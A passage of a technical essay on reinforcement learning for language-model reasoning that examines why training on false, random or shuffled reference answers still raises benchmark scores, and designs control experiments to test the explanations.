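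How to interpret such a curve depends on the kind of wrong label. Adding more inactive labels, meaning wrong answers the model almost never writes, mostly shrinks the useful dataset. The altered answers in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* are probably often inactive. A curve that stays flat under active labels, such as the model's own mistakes, is stronger evidence that training tolerates wrong labels. Neither curve is a substitute for a run in which every reference answer is false.

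The same paper contains an accidental wrong-label experiment. One of its best training examples asks for a wind velocity that works out to the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70, but the stored answer is 12.8. Of 128 outputs from untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 57.8% gave 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% gave 12.8. Grading against 12.8 therefore penalizes the model's usual, more accurate answer, and J starts at about −0.15 or lower.

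Training on this single problem raised the model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 74.0%, while training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it raised the score to 75.2%. Within 100 steps, the model learned to give the stored answer to the training problem instead of the accurate one, as the theory predicts when J is negative. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests, including MATH-500, still rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540.

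The result extends to other models. Training on the same problem with the same stored answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 79.4% and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 46.4%. The Llama gain is notable because larger sets of wrong labels have generally failed to improve that family. But the stored answer, 12.8, is an unusual wrong label, because an output has to set up the right equation to get close to it. The reward therefore still favours mostly correct working.

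These gains probably overstate the label's contribution, for two reasons. First, each figure is the best test score of any checkpoint. Second, the training objective includes a small bonus for varied outputs, and that bonus alone, with no reward for answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score by 27.4 points. If the effects of the bonus and the label simply add, the label accounts for about 11 of the 38 points.

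### Wrong signals outside mathematics

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the same rewards on mathematics and logic puzzles. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that discards uninformative groups. The mathematics runs used DeepScaleR, and the logic runs used SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles. Operation and Counterfactual are two parts of KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning from rules given in the question.

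| Model | Test | Untrained | True | Incorrect | Random | Format | True − incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 14.0 |
| | SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 42.6 |
| | Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 60.8 | 53.6 | 37.2 | 21.6 |
| | Counterfactual | 17.2 | 79.6 | 12.8 | 30.8 | 21.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 12.2 |
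| | SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 20.2 |
| | Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 6.0 |
| | Counterfactual | 86.4 | 88.8 | 83.2 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 5.6 |

"Incorrect reward" could mean either a wrong label or an inverse reward, so anyone reusing the last column as a reference effect should first check the paper's appendix on how the reward works.

True answers gave the best result in every row. On MATH-500, the incorrect reward gave Qwen about half the gain it got from true answers and pushed Llama below its starting point, which fits the pattern Shao and colleagues had found. For Qwen, the incorrect, random and format rewards finished within about 2 points of one another, so that row alone gives no reason to think that false answers teach anything in particular.

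The dependence on true answers is much clearer on SynLogic. Training with true answers raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while training with the incorrect reward reduced it to zero. The untrained model could hardly solve any of these puzzles, so it had little existing skill for a false signal to bring out. On BBH, a broader set of reasoning tasks, the incorrect reward lowered Qwen's score from 45.2% to 30.3%, whereas true answers raised it to 62.7%.

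Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to what they call model-task alignment. They argue that a false reward helps when the model can already solve most of the problems in a few attempts. The results on Operation support this explanation. Both models did well there with several attempts, and both improved with every false reward. Neither could complete the text of the questions word for word, so they probably had not memorized the test. The results on Counterfactual fit less well. Wu and colleagues put it in the same category as Operation, but the incorrect reward lowered both models' scores. The drops of 4.4 and 3.2 points could be noise, because the scores move in steps of 0.4, which suggests the test has only 250 questions. Qwen's lack of improvement is harder to dismiss as noise, because training with true answers added 62 points on the same questions.

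Some of the harm from incorrect and random rewards on logic tasks may come from how the trainer filled its batches. During training on SynLogic, many batches contained few groups with both rewarded and unrewarded outputs. The trainer then sampled once more and, if the batch was still short, filled it with copies of the groups it had. If outputs in the same group rarely received different rewards, a few groups could therefore determine many updates.

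The two teams also got different results from random rewards on Qwen2.5-7B. Shao and colleagues found clear gains from every reward except the random one, while Wu and colleagues measured a 16.7-point gain on MATH-500 with random rewards. Both trained on DeepScaleR, but with different algorithms, clipping limits and learning rates.

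## Explaining a gain that survives a false reference

If a model improves when trained on false references, something other than correct answers must have helped it. Researchers have proposed five explanations: the model learns to give readable answers, the wrong labels are close to the truth, training amplifies a behaviour the model already had, GRPO's clipping rule favours likely outputs, or the test problems were in the model's earlier training data. More than one can apply to the same run. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained about 24 points on MATH-500 from wrong labels. A good explanation should also explain why OLMo and Llama models showed no such gain.

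### Readable answers

An output can match a false reference only if the grading program can read its answer, so training on false references also teaches the model to finish and box its answers. The accuracy gained this way can't exceed the share of answers that were unreadable at the start. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, under its default prompt, gave a readable answer to 78.9% of MATH-500 questions and scored 49.4%, so about 62.6% of its readable answers were right. If training made every answer readable and the same share were right, accuracy would rise by 13 points. Even if every newly readable answer were right, it would rise by only 21.1 points. The wrong-label run gained 24.1 points, so readability can't be the whole explanation.

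Shao and colleagues also tried other prompts on the untrained model. The last column of the table shows accuracy divided by the share of readable answers.

| Prompt | Readable answers | Accuracy | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (reason step by step, box the answer) | 78.9% | 49.4% | 62.6% |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 72.1% | 55.8% | 77.4% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (same request as the default, placed after the question) | 85.4% | 63.2% | 74.0% |
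| Sober (long instructions about the last line) | 93.1% | 61.6% | 66.2% |
| Latin filler text | 84.1% | 68.8% | 81.8% |

The filler text, which is unrelated to mathematics, raised accuracy by 19.4 points without any training, mostly because a larger share of the readable answers were right. So a large part of the reported training gain may come from recovering from a bad starting prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* makes a similar argument about chat templates, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message. Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 with the official template than without it, and much of the apparent gain from training only brings Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template.

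Before training anything else, the experimenter can score the untrained model under several prompts and report the best result as a second baseline. It also helps to report, for each trained model, the share of answers that are readable and the accuracy among those answers. The decisive test is to train on false references starting from a model that already gives readable answers almost every time, perhaps after brief fine-tuning on the format alone. If false references no longer help that model, the original gain probably came from more answers being readable.

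### Wrong labels close to the truth

Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the true answer, so outputs that match them contain mostly correct reasoning. Training can then reinforce the right method even though the reward penalizes correct answers. Suppose 30% of the outputs to a problem are correct, 20% use the right method but make a slip that leads to the wrong label, and 50% use a wrong method. Outputs that match the label have an advantage of +2.0, and all others have −0.5. Outputs with the right method therefore average +0.5, while those with a wrong method average −0.5.

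The effect reverses if the label comes from a wrong method. With the same shares, the correct outputs have an advantage of −0.5 and the wrong-method outputs average about +0.2. The direction of the effect depends on how the model reached the label, which can't always be inferred from the size of the error. For 7 + 5 × 3, the label 15 is further than 21 from the correct answer, 22, but an output that reaches 15 by stopping after the multiplication is correct up to that point.

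The wind-velocity problem with the stored answer 12.8 fits this explanation. For the larger set of wrong labels, Shao and colleagues offer the idea as a hypothesis and don't measure how close the labels were to the correct answers. Zhu and Kang's results count against it. Their cleaned labels are mistakes by the same model on the same dataset, so they should include plenty of near misses, but training on them worked no better than a format reward. The effects of slips and wrong methods may have cancelled out.

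Testing whether closeness to the truth explains the gain would require two sets of wrong labels for the same problems. A strong model or a human reader could sort the starting model's wrong answers into those caused by a slip and those caused by a wrong method. The experimenter would then build one set of labels from each group, with similar match rates. If closeness to the truth explains the gain, training on the slip labels should produce a larger gain than either training on the method-error labels or training with a format reward.

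The false reference's closeness to the true answer matters far more when the reward gives partial credit. *Reasoning or Memorization?* uses such a reward for arithmetic with long decimal answers. The reward starts at 1 and loses up to 0.5 for absolute error and up to 0.5 for relative error. If the true answer is 100 and the false reference is 101, an output of 100 gets 0.495 and an output of 5 gets 0.025. Training on the false reference then directly rewards correct answers, so a control with this kind of reward needs references far from the truth.

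### A habit the model already had

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it has no way to run the code and has to make up the output itself. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Before training, it appeared in 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 responses. Accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. (The paper also prints 35.0% and 29% for responses without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.)

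If outputs with code match a false reference more often than outputs without it, training will favour code. With every reward except the random one, the share of responses with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, the share rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. With true answers, the share rose and then gradually fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

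The table below breaks down the results of the wrong-label run after 150 steps. The last column is the number of additional questions the model answered correctly, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Before → after training | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 301 | 60.5% | 69.8% | 28 |
| Code → words | 24 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 4 |
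| Words → code | 129 | 22.5% | 77.5% | 71 |
| Words → words | 46 | 43.5% | 82.6% | 18 |

Questions where the model switched from words to code account for 71 of the 121 gained, or 59%. The other 50 came mostly from questions where the model didn't change its approach, so it must also have improved in some other way.

Shao and colleagues then changed the amount of code directly. When they forced every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python," the untrained model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. This 15.0-point gain is a reasonable estimate of what more code can add by itself, and it is well short of 24 points. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward for any response that contained the word "python". After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its answers. The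 two Qwen2.5-Math models gained about as much as they had from the forced sentence, or more, while other models improved little.

The opposite test discouraged code by rewarding an output only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". The format reward then no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests that the format gain depended on code. But the wrong-label gain was as large as before on MATH-500, and smaller but still present on the harder AMC and AIME problems. Code reasoning is therefore not necessary for the wrong-label gain on MATH-500, even if it contributed to it in the original run.

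Shao and colleagues think another habit, such as avoiding repetition, may have replaced the banned one. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and rewarding outputs in which no string occurs more than ten times also improved their scores on MATH-500 and AMC. But a format reward should discourage endless repetition too, so this doesn't explain why the ban stopped the format gain and left the wrong-label gain intact. The wrong-label gain may also come from the correct answers that Zhu and Kang later found among the wrong labels. Repeating the ban with the cleaned labels would test this, and I expect at least part of the surviving gain would disappear.

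Other models provide better evidence for the habit explanation, because some of them are less accurate when they write code. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its responses and scored 39.9% on those, compared with 61.5% on the rest. Training on wrong labels made it write less code, and its accuracy rose. Averaged over the rewards that changed its approach, 93.9% of its gain came from questions on which it switched from code to words. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2-7B fine-tuned on instructions, wrote code in 98% of its responses and also did worse with it. Training on wrong labels didn't reduce its use of code, and its accuracy fell. Once responses also had to be free of code to earn the reward, the same wrong labels raised its accuracy by 5.5 points, and the format reward raised it by 8.9.

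Another model may have a different habit. To find it, the experimenter can sample the model before this training and compare accuracy with and without each candidate feature, such as code, short outputs or a restatement of the question. If a feature predicts both correctness and matches to the false reference, the experimenter should test it in two training runs, one that rewards only the feature and one that uses the false reference but bans the feature. If the gain appears in the first run and disappears in the second, the habit is very likely the cause.

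### How clipping can favour likely outputs

The first three explanations apply only if the reward depends in some way on the output. A random reward does not depend on it, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points when trained with one. Shao and colleagues attribute this gain to the clipping rule in GRPO.

Their argument starts with the average push on a token. When a coin toss sets the reward, the advantage A is independent of the output and averages zero. Without clipping, the push is A times the gradient of the probability ratio ρ, so

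$$E[A\,\nabla\rho] = E[A]\;E[\nabla\rho] = 0$$

This requires A and ρ to be independent. They are independent if the trainer uses each output for only one update, because any earlier updates in the same step used outputs from other problems.

Clipping removes the push when A is positive and ρ is above 1 + ε, and when A is negative and ρ is below 1 − ε. Let μ be the contribution of positive advantages to the average, P(A > 0) × E[A | A > 0]. Since A averages zero, negative advantages contribute −μ. Adding whatever clipping has left in place gives

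$$\text{average push} = \begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

With ε = 0.2, clipping limits a token's update once its probability has moved more than 20% from its value at the start of the step.

The pull is uneven because no probability can exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping can reverse a fall below 0.68 but not a rise. A token that starts at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so even a tiny rise may trigger the pull downwards. Over many random updates, likely tokens should therefore become more likely. The formula describes only a single update, and it is a conjecture that these small effects build up over a run.

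If this explanation is right, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. That would help Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which usually writes code to solve problems and is more accurate when it does, but not a model like OLMo2-7B, which never writes code.

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways: switching it off in the code, making each update batch large enough to hold all of a step's outputs, and collecting fewer outputs per step. The last two leave one update per step, so clipping never applies. With clipping, the average token probability rose, code became more common and accuracy improved. Without it, token probabilities stayed roughly constant and accuracy did not reliably improve.

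These runs aren't a clean comparison, though. The runs with one update per step were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates. Runs with clipping switched off in the code made the full number, but their results varied enormously between seeds, and some reached high accuracy.

### The dispute over clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with closely matching settings and found almost the opposite. Over several runs, accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

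Chen and colleagues also derive a bound on the size of the clipping effect. With these settings, the average absolute size of the unclipped signal is at least 17 times that of the clipping correction. They conclude that clipping bias is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal.

The bound doesn't establish this conclusion, because it compares only absolute sizes. Under random rewards, the unclipped signal is equally likely to push in either direction, so it mostly cancels out over many updates, while a bias always pushes the same way. The sum of n random pushes grows roughly with √n, and the sum of n steady pushes grows with n. A steady push one-seventeenth as large would therefore catch up after about 17², or 289, pushes, and a training run contains far more than that. The real clipping bias may be much smaller or less steady, but the bound doesn't rule out a cumulative effect.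 The calculation also uses the learning rate as the step size in a simplified model that updates token probabilities directly, whereas real training changes parameters that all tokens share.

The training runs are stronger evidence than the bound. Both teams saw some unclipped runs improve, so clipping isn't necessary for a gain from random rewards. Mao and colleagues also found large gains in OLMo-2 even though clipping almost never occurred. The teams disagree about whether clipping makes a gain more likely, and results vary too much between seeds for either set of runs to settle this.

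Chen and colleagues also examined entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. During random-reward training, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs with clipping and some without, so lower entropy can't be the general cause of the gains. Concentrating on the most likely outputs should help when those outputs are usually correct and hurt when they aren't. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME exams instead, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

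Their own explanation is that strong models suffer less from random rewards. In a group of G outputs with c correct, they define the damage as the reward signal that correct outputs lose when random rewards replace true ones. Its expected value is

$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

which falls as c rises from half the group towards all of it. But it falls in the same way as c drops towards zero, so a model with 4 correct outputs out of 16 suffers the same expected damage as one with 12. The expression is also exactly equal to the signal that true rewards would have given. On average, random rewards therefore destroy the whole signal for weak and strong models alike. This account may help explain why some runs fluctuate more than others, but it doesn't explain why accuracy rises.

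R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping. It collapsed around step 150, when its gradients exploded. The model also improved when trained with clipping. So random rewards can help a Llama model, although some of the gain may have come from finishing more answers within the 8,192-token limit.

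To test clipping properly, the experimenter should switch it off in the code, keep the number of updates the same, and run at least six seeds per condition. The experimenter should also log the share of clipped tokens and the average token probability. A wrong-label control needs its own version of this test, because a wrong label can push the model in a particular direction without any clipping. Zhu and Kang made one update per step, which rules out clipping, and their wrong-label model still did slightly better than the untrained one on first attempts.

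### Test problems in the pretraining data

A model may have seen the test questions and their solutions during pretraining. Training with almost any reward could then raise its score by making it more likely to reproduce a remembered solution in a readable form. The gain would be weak evidence of how well the model handles new problems.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for memorization by cutting off each question partway and asking the model to continue. A model that hasn't seen the question should rarely guess the missing words. The table gives the share of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60% of the text.

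| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when shown only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen's score was 2.0%. Qwen's pretraining data therefore almost certainly contained much of MATH-500.

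That shows the model remembers the questions, but linking memory to the training gain needs separate evidence. The team looked for it on a new benchmark, RandomCalculation, which a program generates from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five calculation steps and tested it on another 300, then did the same with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of its 16 attempts before training. Random rewards were unstable and gave no reliable gain. An inverse reward quickly destroyed performance. Rewarding the model for matching its own majority wrong answers brought small, unsteady gains at best, and these faded on the ten-step problems.

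The paper concludes that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment doesn't establish this, because RandomCalculation is not only newer than MATH-500 but also very different. It consists entirely of long arithmetic, the training problems are different, and the correct reward gives partial credit. A habit such as writing code may help with word problems but be useless for computing 35³ to many decimal places when the code isn't run. The habit explanation would then predict the same result as contamination.

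The paper also compares each model's outputs before and after training, scoring their text overlap from 0 to 1. With majority wrong labels, the overlap was 0.563 on MATH-500 and 0.251 on five-step arithmetic. The authors take the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign of memorization. But long strings of digits may produce low overlap even between two outputs from the same model, so the comparison needs that same-model overlap as a baseline.

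*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the network that it says switch the model from reasoning to memorized answers. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model could also go from wrong to right by finishing its answer or by switching to code, so this definition partly assumes that the gain comes from memorization.

There is good evidence that contamination isn't the only cause of the gain. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps its accuracy when they change the numbers in familiar questions. Memorized answers can't explain this, though a memorized method might. Random rewards also raised OLMo-2's accuracy on Mao and colleagues' synthetic arithmetic. But false rewards had little effect on AIME 2025, as we would expect if contamination were the cause.

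Without any new training, the experimenter can check for contamination by running the partial-question test on every test question, then comparing the gain on questions the model can complete with the gain on those it can't. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B would give groups of 273 and 227 questions, large enough for a useful comparison. If the model's starting accuracy is much higher on one group, comparing questions of similar starting accuracy avoids a ceiling effect. If the gain is confined to the questions the model can complete, contamination is the likely cause. The next step is to test the same trained models on newly written problems of the same style and difficulty as the original test.

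### Why random rewards helped and random labels hurt

None of the five explanations readily accounts for one pair of results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards raised the model's accuracy in Shao and colleagues' experiments, while Zhu and Kang's random integer labels lowered it below that of the untrained model. Neither signal contains useful information about the right answers.

Random labels rarely match an output, but the rarity of rewards can't fully explain their result, because random rewards helped even when each output had only a 0.001 chance of being rewarded. With 16 outputs per problem and 64 problems per step, that chance gives about one informative group per step, compared with roughly one every four steps for the random labels. Both runs therefore depended on very few groups.

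The two runs differ more clearly in which outputs they rewarded. In each informative group, a random reward favors outputs regardless of whether they are correct, so across many groups it reinforces correct outputs as often as it penalizes them. A random label almost always rewards a wrong output and penalizes any correct ones in its group, and these errors add up because they push in the same direction.

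Gupta and Joshi find in their survey that random checker errors mostly slow learning, while errors tied to particular inputs can gradually reduce accuracy. A random label is tied to its problem and stays the same on every pass. However, keeping the error the same throughout a group isn't always worse. In a study by Plesner and colleagues that the survey describes, reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Zhu and Kang's model also saw each label only twice, so it had little chance to learn which label went with which problem.

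Every rewarded output also ended in a whole number. The model may have learned to prefer whole numbers even when the answer is a fraction or contains a square root. If so, accuracy should fall most on questions whose answers are not whole numbers and least on AIME, where every answer is a whole number.

The training settings may matter as much as the labels. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain from random rewards with one update per step, which is how Zhu and Kang trained. Nobody has shown that random rewards help at Zhu and Kang's higher learning rate either, so random rewards might also have lowered accuracy under their settings. Chance could have contributed too, because random-reward runs vary a lot.

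Several runs would separate these explanations:

- Train on the random labels with Shao and colleagues' learning rate and number of updates. If accuracy no longer falls, the labels did harm only in combination with the other settings.
- Keep Zhu and Kang's settings and score outputs against the random labels, but permute the rewards within each group before computing advantages. This keeps payment just as rare at the start and no longer favours wrong answers. If accuracy still falls, the settings and the rarity of rewards are enough to cause the damage.
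- Draw new random labels at every pass. If the damage is the same, it doesn't depend on a fixed label for each problem.

The second run is the most informative because it changes only which outputs receive reward. Each run needs several seeds, and the experimenter should save checkpoints throughout.

### From an observed pattern to the next run

The patterns below can overlap, and the checks that need no training are worth doing first.

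| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next run or check |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained model gains nearly as much from a different prompt | A poor starting prompt | Score the untrained model under several prompts and repeat training from the best one |
| The false-reference run matches the format run, and accuracy among readable answers hardly changes | Readable answers | Start from a model that already gives readable answers |
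| The false-reference run clearly beats the format run | Correct labels hidden among the wrong ones, or labels close to the truth | Clean the labels, then compare slips with method errors at equal match rates |
| One style of working becomes much more common as accuracy rises | An existing habit | Reward the habit alone, then ban it while keeping the false references |
| Random rewards help reliably with clipping and not without it, at equal numbers of updates | Clipping bias | Vary the clipping threshold and see whether the gain changes with the share of clipped tokens |
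| Random rewards help in only a few seeds | Chance differences between runs | Add seeds and report every run |
| The gain is confined to questions that the model can complete from partial text | Test problems in the pretraining data | Test the same models on new problems of similar style and difficulty |
| Random rewards help but random labels hurt | Consistently rewarding wrong outputs, or different training settings | Match the settings, then permute the random-label rewards within each group |

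## Running the control when the reward reads the reference as text

In the controls so far, the verifier only checked whether two answers were equal. This is the easy case, because the experimenter can count the outputs that match a false reference, and all other outputs get no reward.

Exact matching works poorly when answers are phrases or whole essays, so researchers have built rewards that use the reference as text. Some use the probability that the model assigns to the reference, some count the words that an output shares with it, and some pass both texts to a judge model. With probabilities and word counts, almost every output gets a slightly different score, even against a reference from an unrelated problem. As with Gwak and Ritter's small bonus, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns tiny differences into large advantages. A shuffled run can therefore keep making full-sized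 updates towards outputs that score slightly higher against an unrelated text. No published training run appears to have used shuffled references with any of these rewards, so most of what follows about their effects comes from the formulas.

### The probability of the reference

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduce a method called VeriFree. The model writes its reasoning z for a question x. The trainer then removes the model's own answer, puts the reference y* in its place, and computes how likely the model was to write it:

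$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

If only one string counts as correct, this reward has the same average as exact matching but varies less, because the trainer computes the probability of the correct answer instead of sampling an answer.

The update has two parts. For a group of G outputs it is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[A_i\,\nabla \log \pi(z_i \mid x) + R_i\,\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z_i)\Big]$$

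where A_i is the reward of output i minus the mean reward of the others. The first part makes better-scoring reasoning more likely. The second trains the model to write the reference after that reasoning, and its weight R_i is never negative. With the shuffled reference 15, VeriFree would directly teach the model to answer 15 to 7 + 5 × 3.

That lesson is weak when the false reference is unlikely. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that VeriFree produces no learning if the model starts with almost no chance of reaching the reference. VeriFree also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small rewards stay small. JEPO and LaTRO, two related methods that Zhou and colleagues discuss, give the second part a constant weight of 1. They would push the model towards every false reference at full strength, much as supervised training does with random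 image labels. They also reward the reasoning with the logarithm of the probability. On that scale, the gap between one chance in a million and one in a hundred million is about twice the gap between 90% and 10%, so even a very unlikely reference can give different outputs clearly different rewards.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the probabilities of the reference's tokens instead of multiplying them, then subtract a baseline:

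$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t \in y^*} p_t, \qquad \hat r = \operatorname{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1)$$

Here r′ is the same average when the model gets no reasoning before the answer. Averaging makes the reward less sensitive to a single unlikely token. In the paper's example, token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 give a product five times smaller than 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, but the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. In a control, however, averaging can give a completely wrong reference a fairly high score. If the swapped reference is "12 square centimetres", the model may give "12" a very low probability but "centimetres" a high one after "square".

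Subtracting r′ removes less of this than it seems to. GRPO already subtracts the group's mean, so subtracting the same number from every output's score doesn't change the advantages unless the result is clipped. Clipping will often happen under a false reference, because reasoning that reaches the right answer usually makes a wrong one less likely, so r falls below r′ and the reward becomes zero. If this happens to every output in a group, the group produces no update. Yu and colleagues also discard problems whose scores vary little, but their cutoff follows a running average of the variation. In a shuffled run, the cutoff would fall along with the scores, and the filter would still let many problems through.

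A shuffled reference could reward both doubt and a definite final answer. Suppose the shuffled reference is 15, and one output reasons firmly to 22 while another breaks off in doubt. The model might give 15 a probability of 0.001 after the first and 0.05 after the second, so the doubtful output would get the higher reward. But reasoning that ends with a single number makes every short number more likely than reasoning that wanders off the subject, so the same reference can also reward a definite answer. Which effect is stronger depends on the model's outputs.

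The length of the reference matters too, especially when the reward multiplies token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens. When Yu and colleagues replaced their average of token probabilities with the product, which is the likelihood of the whole sequence, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. A shuffle for these rewards should therefore match answers by number of tokens as well as by type.

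### Partial credit for a near miss

VeriFree and RLPR score the reasoning and ignore the answer that the model wrote. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score the written answer a. Their reward is the probability of the reference a*, averaged over the kinds of reasoning that would lead the model to a. They estimate it from M sampled solutions s₁ to s_M:

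$$\rho(a, a^*) = \frac{\sum_{j} \pi(a \mid s_j, x)\;\pi(a^* \mid s_j, x)}{\sum_{j} \pi(a \mid s_j, x)}$$

Their example problem asks how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The reference answer is 14. An answer of 14 scored 0.752, 13 scored 0.313, and 94 scored 0.00004.

The formula gives an answer a high score when the solutions that lead to it also make the reference likely. Xiao and colleagues attribute the partial credit for the answer 13 to its closeness to the reference, 14, but the formula doesn't measure the distance between the two numbers. The answer probably gets partial credit because someone who lists the right multiples but miscounts by one will get 13. A number far from 14 could score just as well if it came from similar working.

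This partial credit can turn a wrong label into a reward for the right answer. Suppose the stored answer were 13. Let p be the average probability that the solutions give to 14, and m the average they give to 13. The top line of the formula stays the same when the two answers trade places, so

$$\rho(14, 13) = \rho(13, 14)\,\frac{m}{p} = 0.313\,\frac{m}{p}$$

Xiao and colleagues prove that the average reward over all outputs equals the chance of an exact match, which is m here. Correct outputs therefore earn more than average whenever p is below 0.313. If the model gives 14 on 20% of its attempts and 13 on 10%, a correct output earns about 0.157, compared with an average of 0.10. An exact-match verifier would give it zero.

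In general, a false reference favours the correct answer when its own score against the true reference exceeds p, the model's accuracy on that problem. A reference of 94, which scores 0.00004, would almost always work against correct answers. The distance between swapped answers therefore determines what a control with this reward tests, and the experimenter should measure it with the reward itself before training. To do this, the experimenter can score each proposed false reference as if the model had written it, with the true answer as the reference, and replace any that scores above p.

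### Word overlap

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, train models to follow instructions with BLEU, a measure from machine translation, as the reward:

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The term p_n is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and w_n is the weight given to p_n. The lengths of the output and the reference are c and r. Smoothing keeps the score above zero when none of the longer sequences match.

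Two texts on different subjects still share common words, headings, list markers and stock phrases. Length also affects the score. An output half as long as the reference keeps only 37% of its score, while a much longer one adds words that match nothing, which lowers p_n. A model trained on shuffled references can therefore learn how long the dataset's answers usually are and how they are laid out. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the world population in 2000 in Ukrainian and in English. The better response matches the reference on the headings "Ukrainian" and "English" and on the figure of 6.1 billion. It would still earn reward for those headings if the reference came from another question asking for the same two languages.

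Surface features can also predict which of two responses people prefer. In about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' responses, users preferred the response with the higher BLEU score against five references 74.2% of the time. They preferred the longer response 65.1% of the time.

Chang and colleagues ran a control with random rewards. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.3 on four instruction-following tests before training, 35.3 after training with random rewards and 44.6 after training with BLEU rewards. The figures for Qwen2.5-3B were 30.1, 25.8 and 33.8. So random rewards can't account for the gains. But this control can't show whether the models learned from the content of the references or from their length and layout, because random rewards don't depend on any of these. Shuffling references among instructions of the same kind, such as letters with letters,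 would keep most of the style and remove most of the content. Comparing that run with one that used correctly matched references would help show how much the content contributed.

### Judge models

A judge model receives the question q, the reference r and the candidate answer c, and returns a verdict, v = LLM(q, r, c). Including q makes a shuffled control unreliable, because a judge that can answer the question may grade the candidate against its own answer and disregard the reference.

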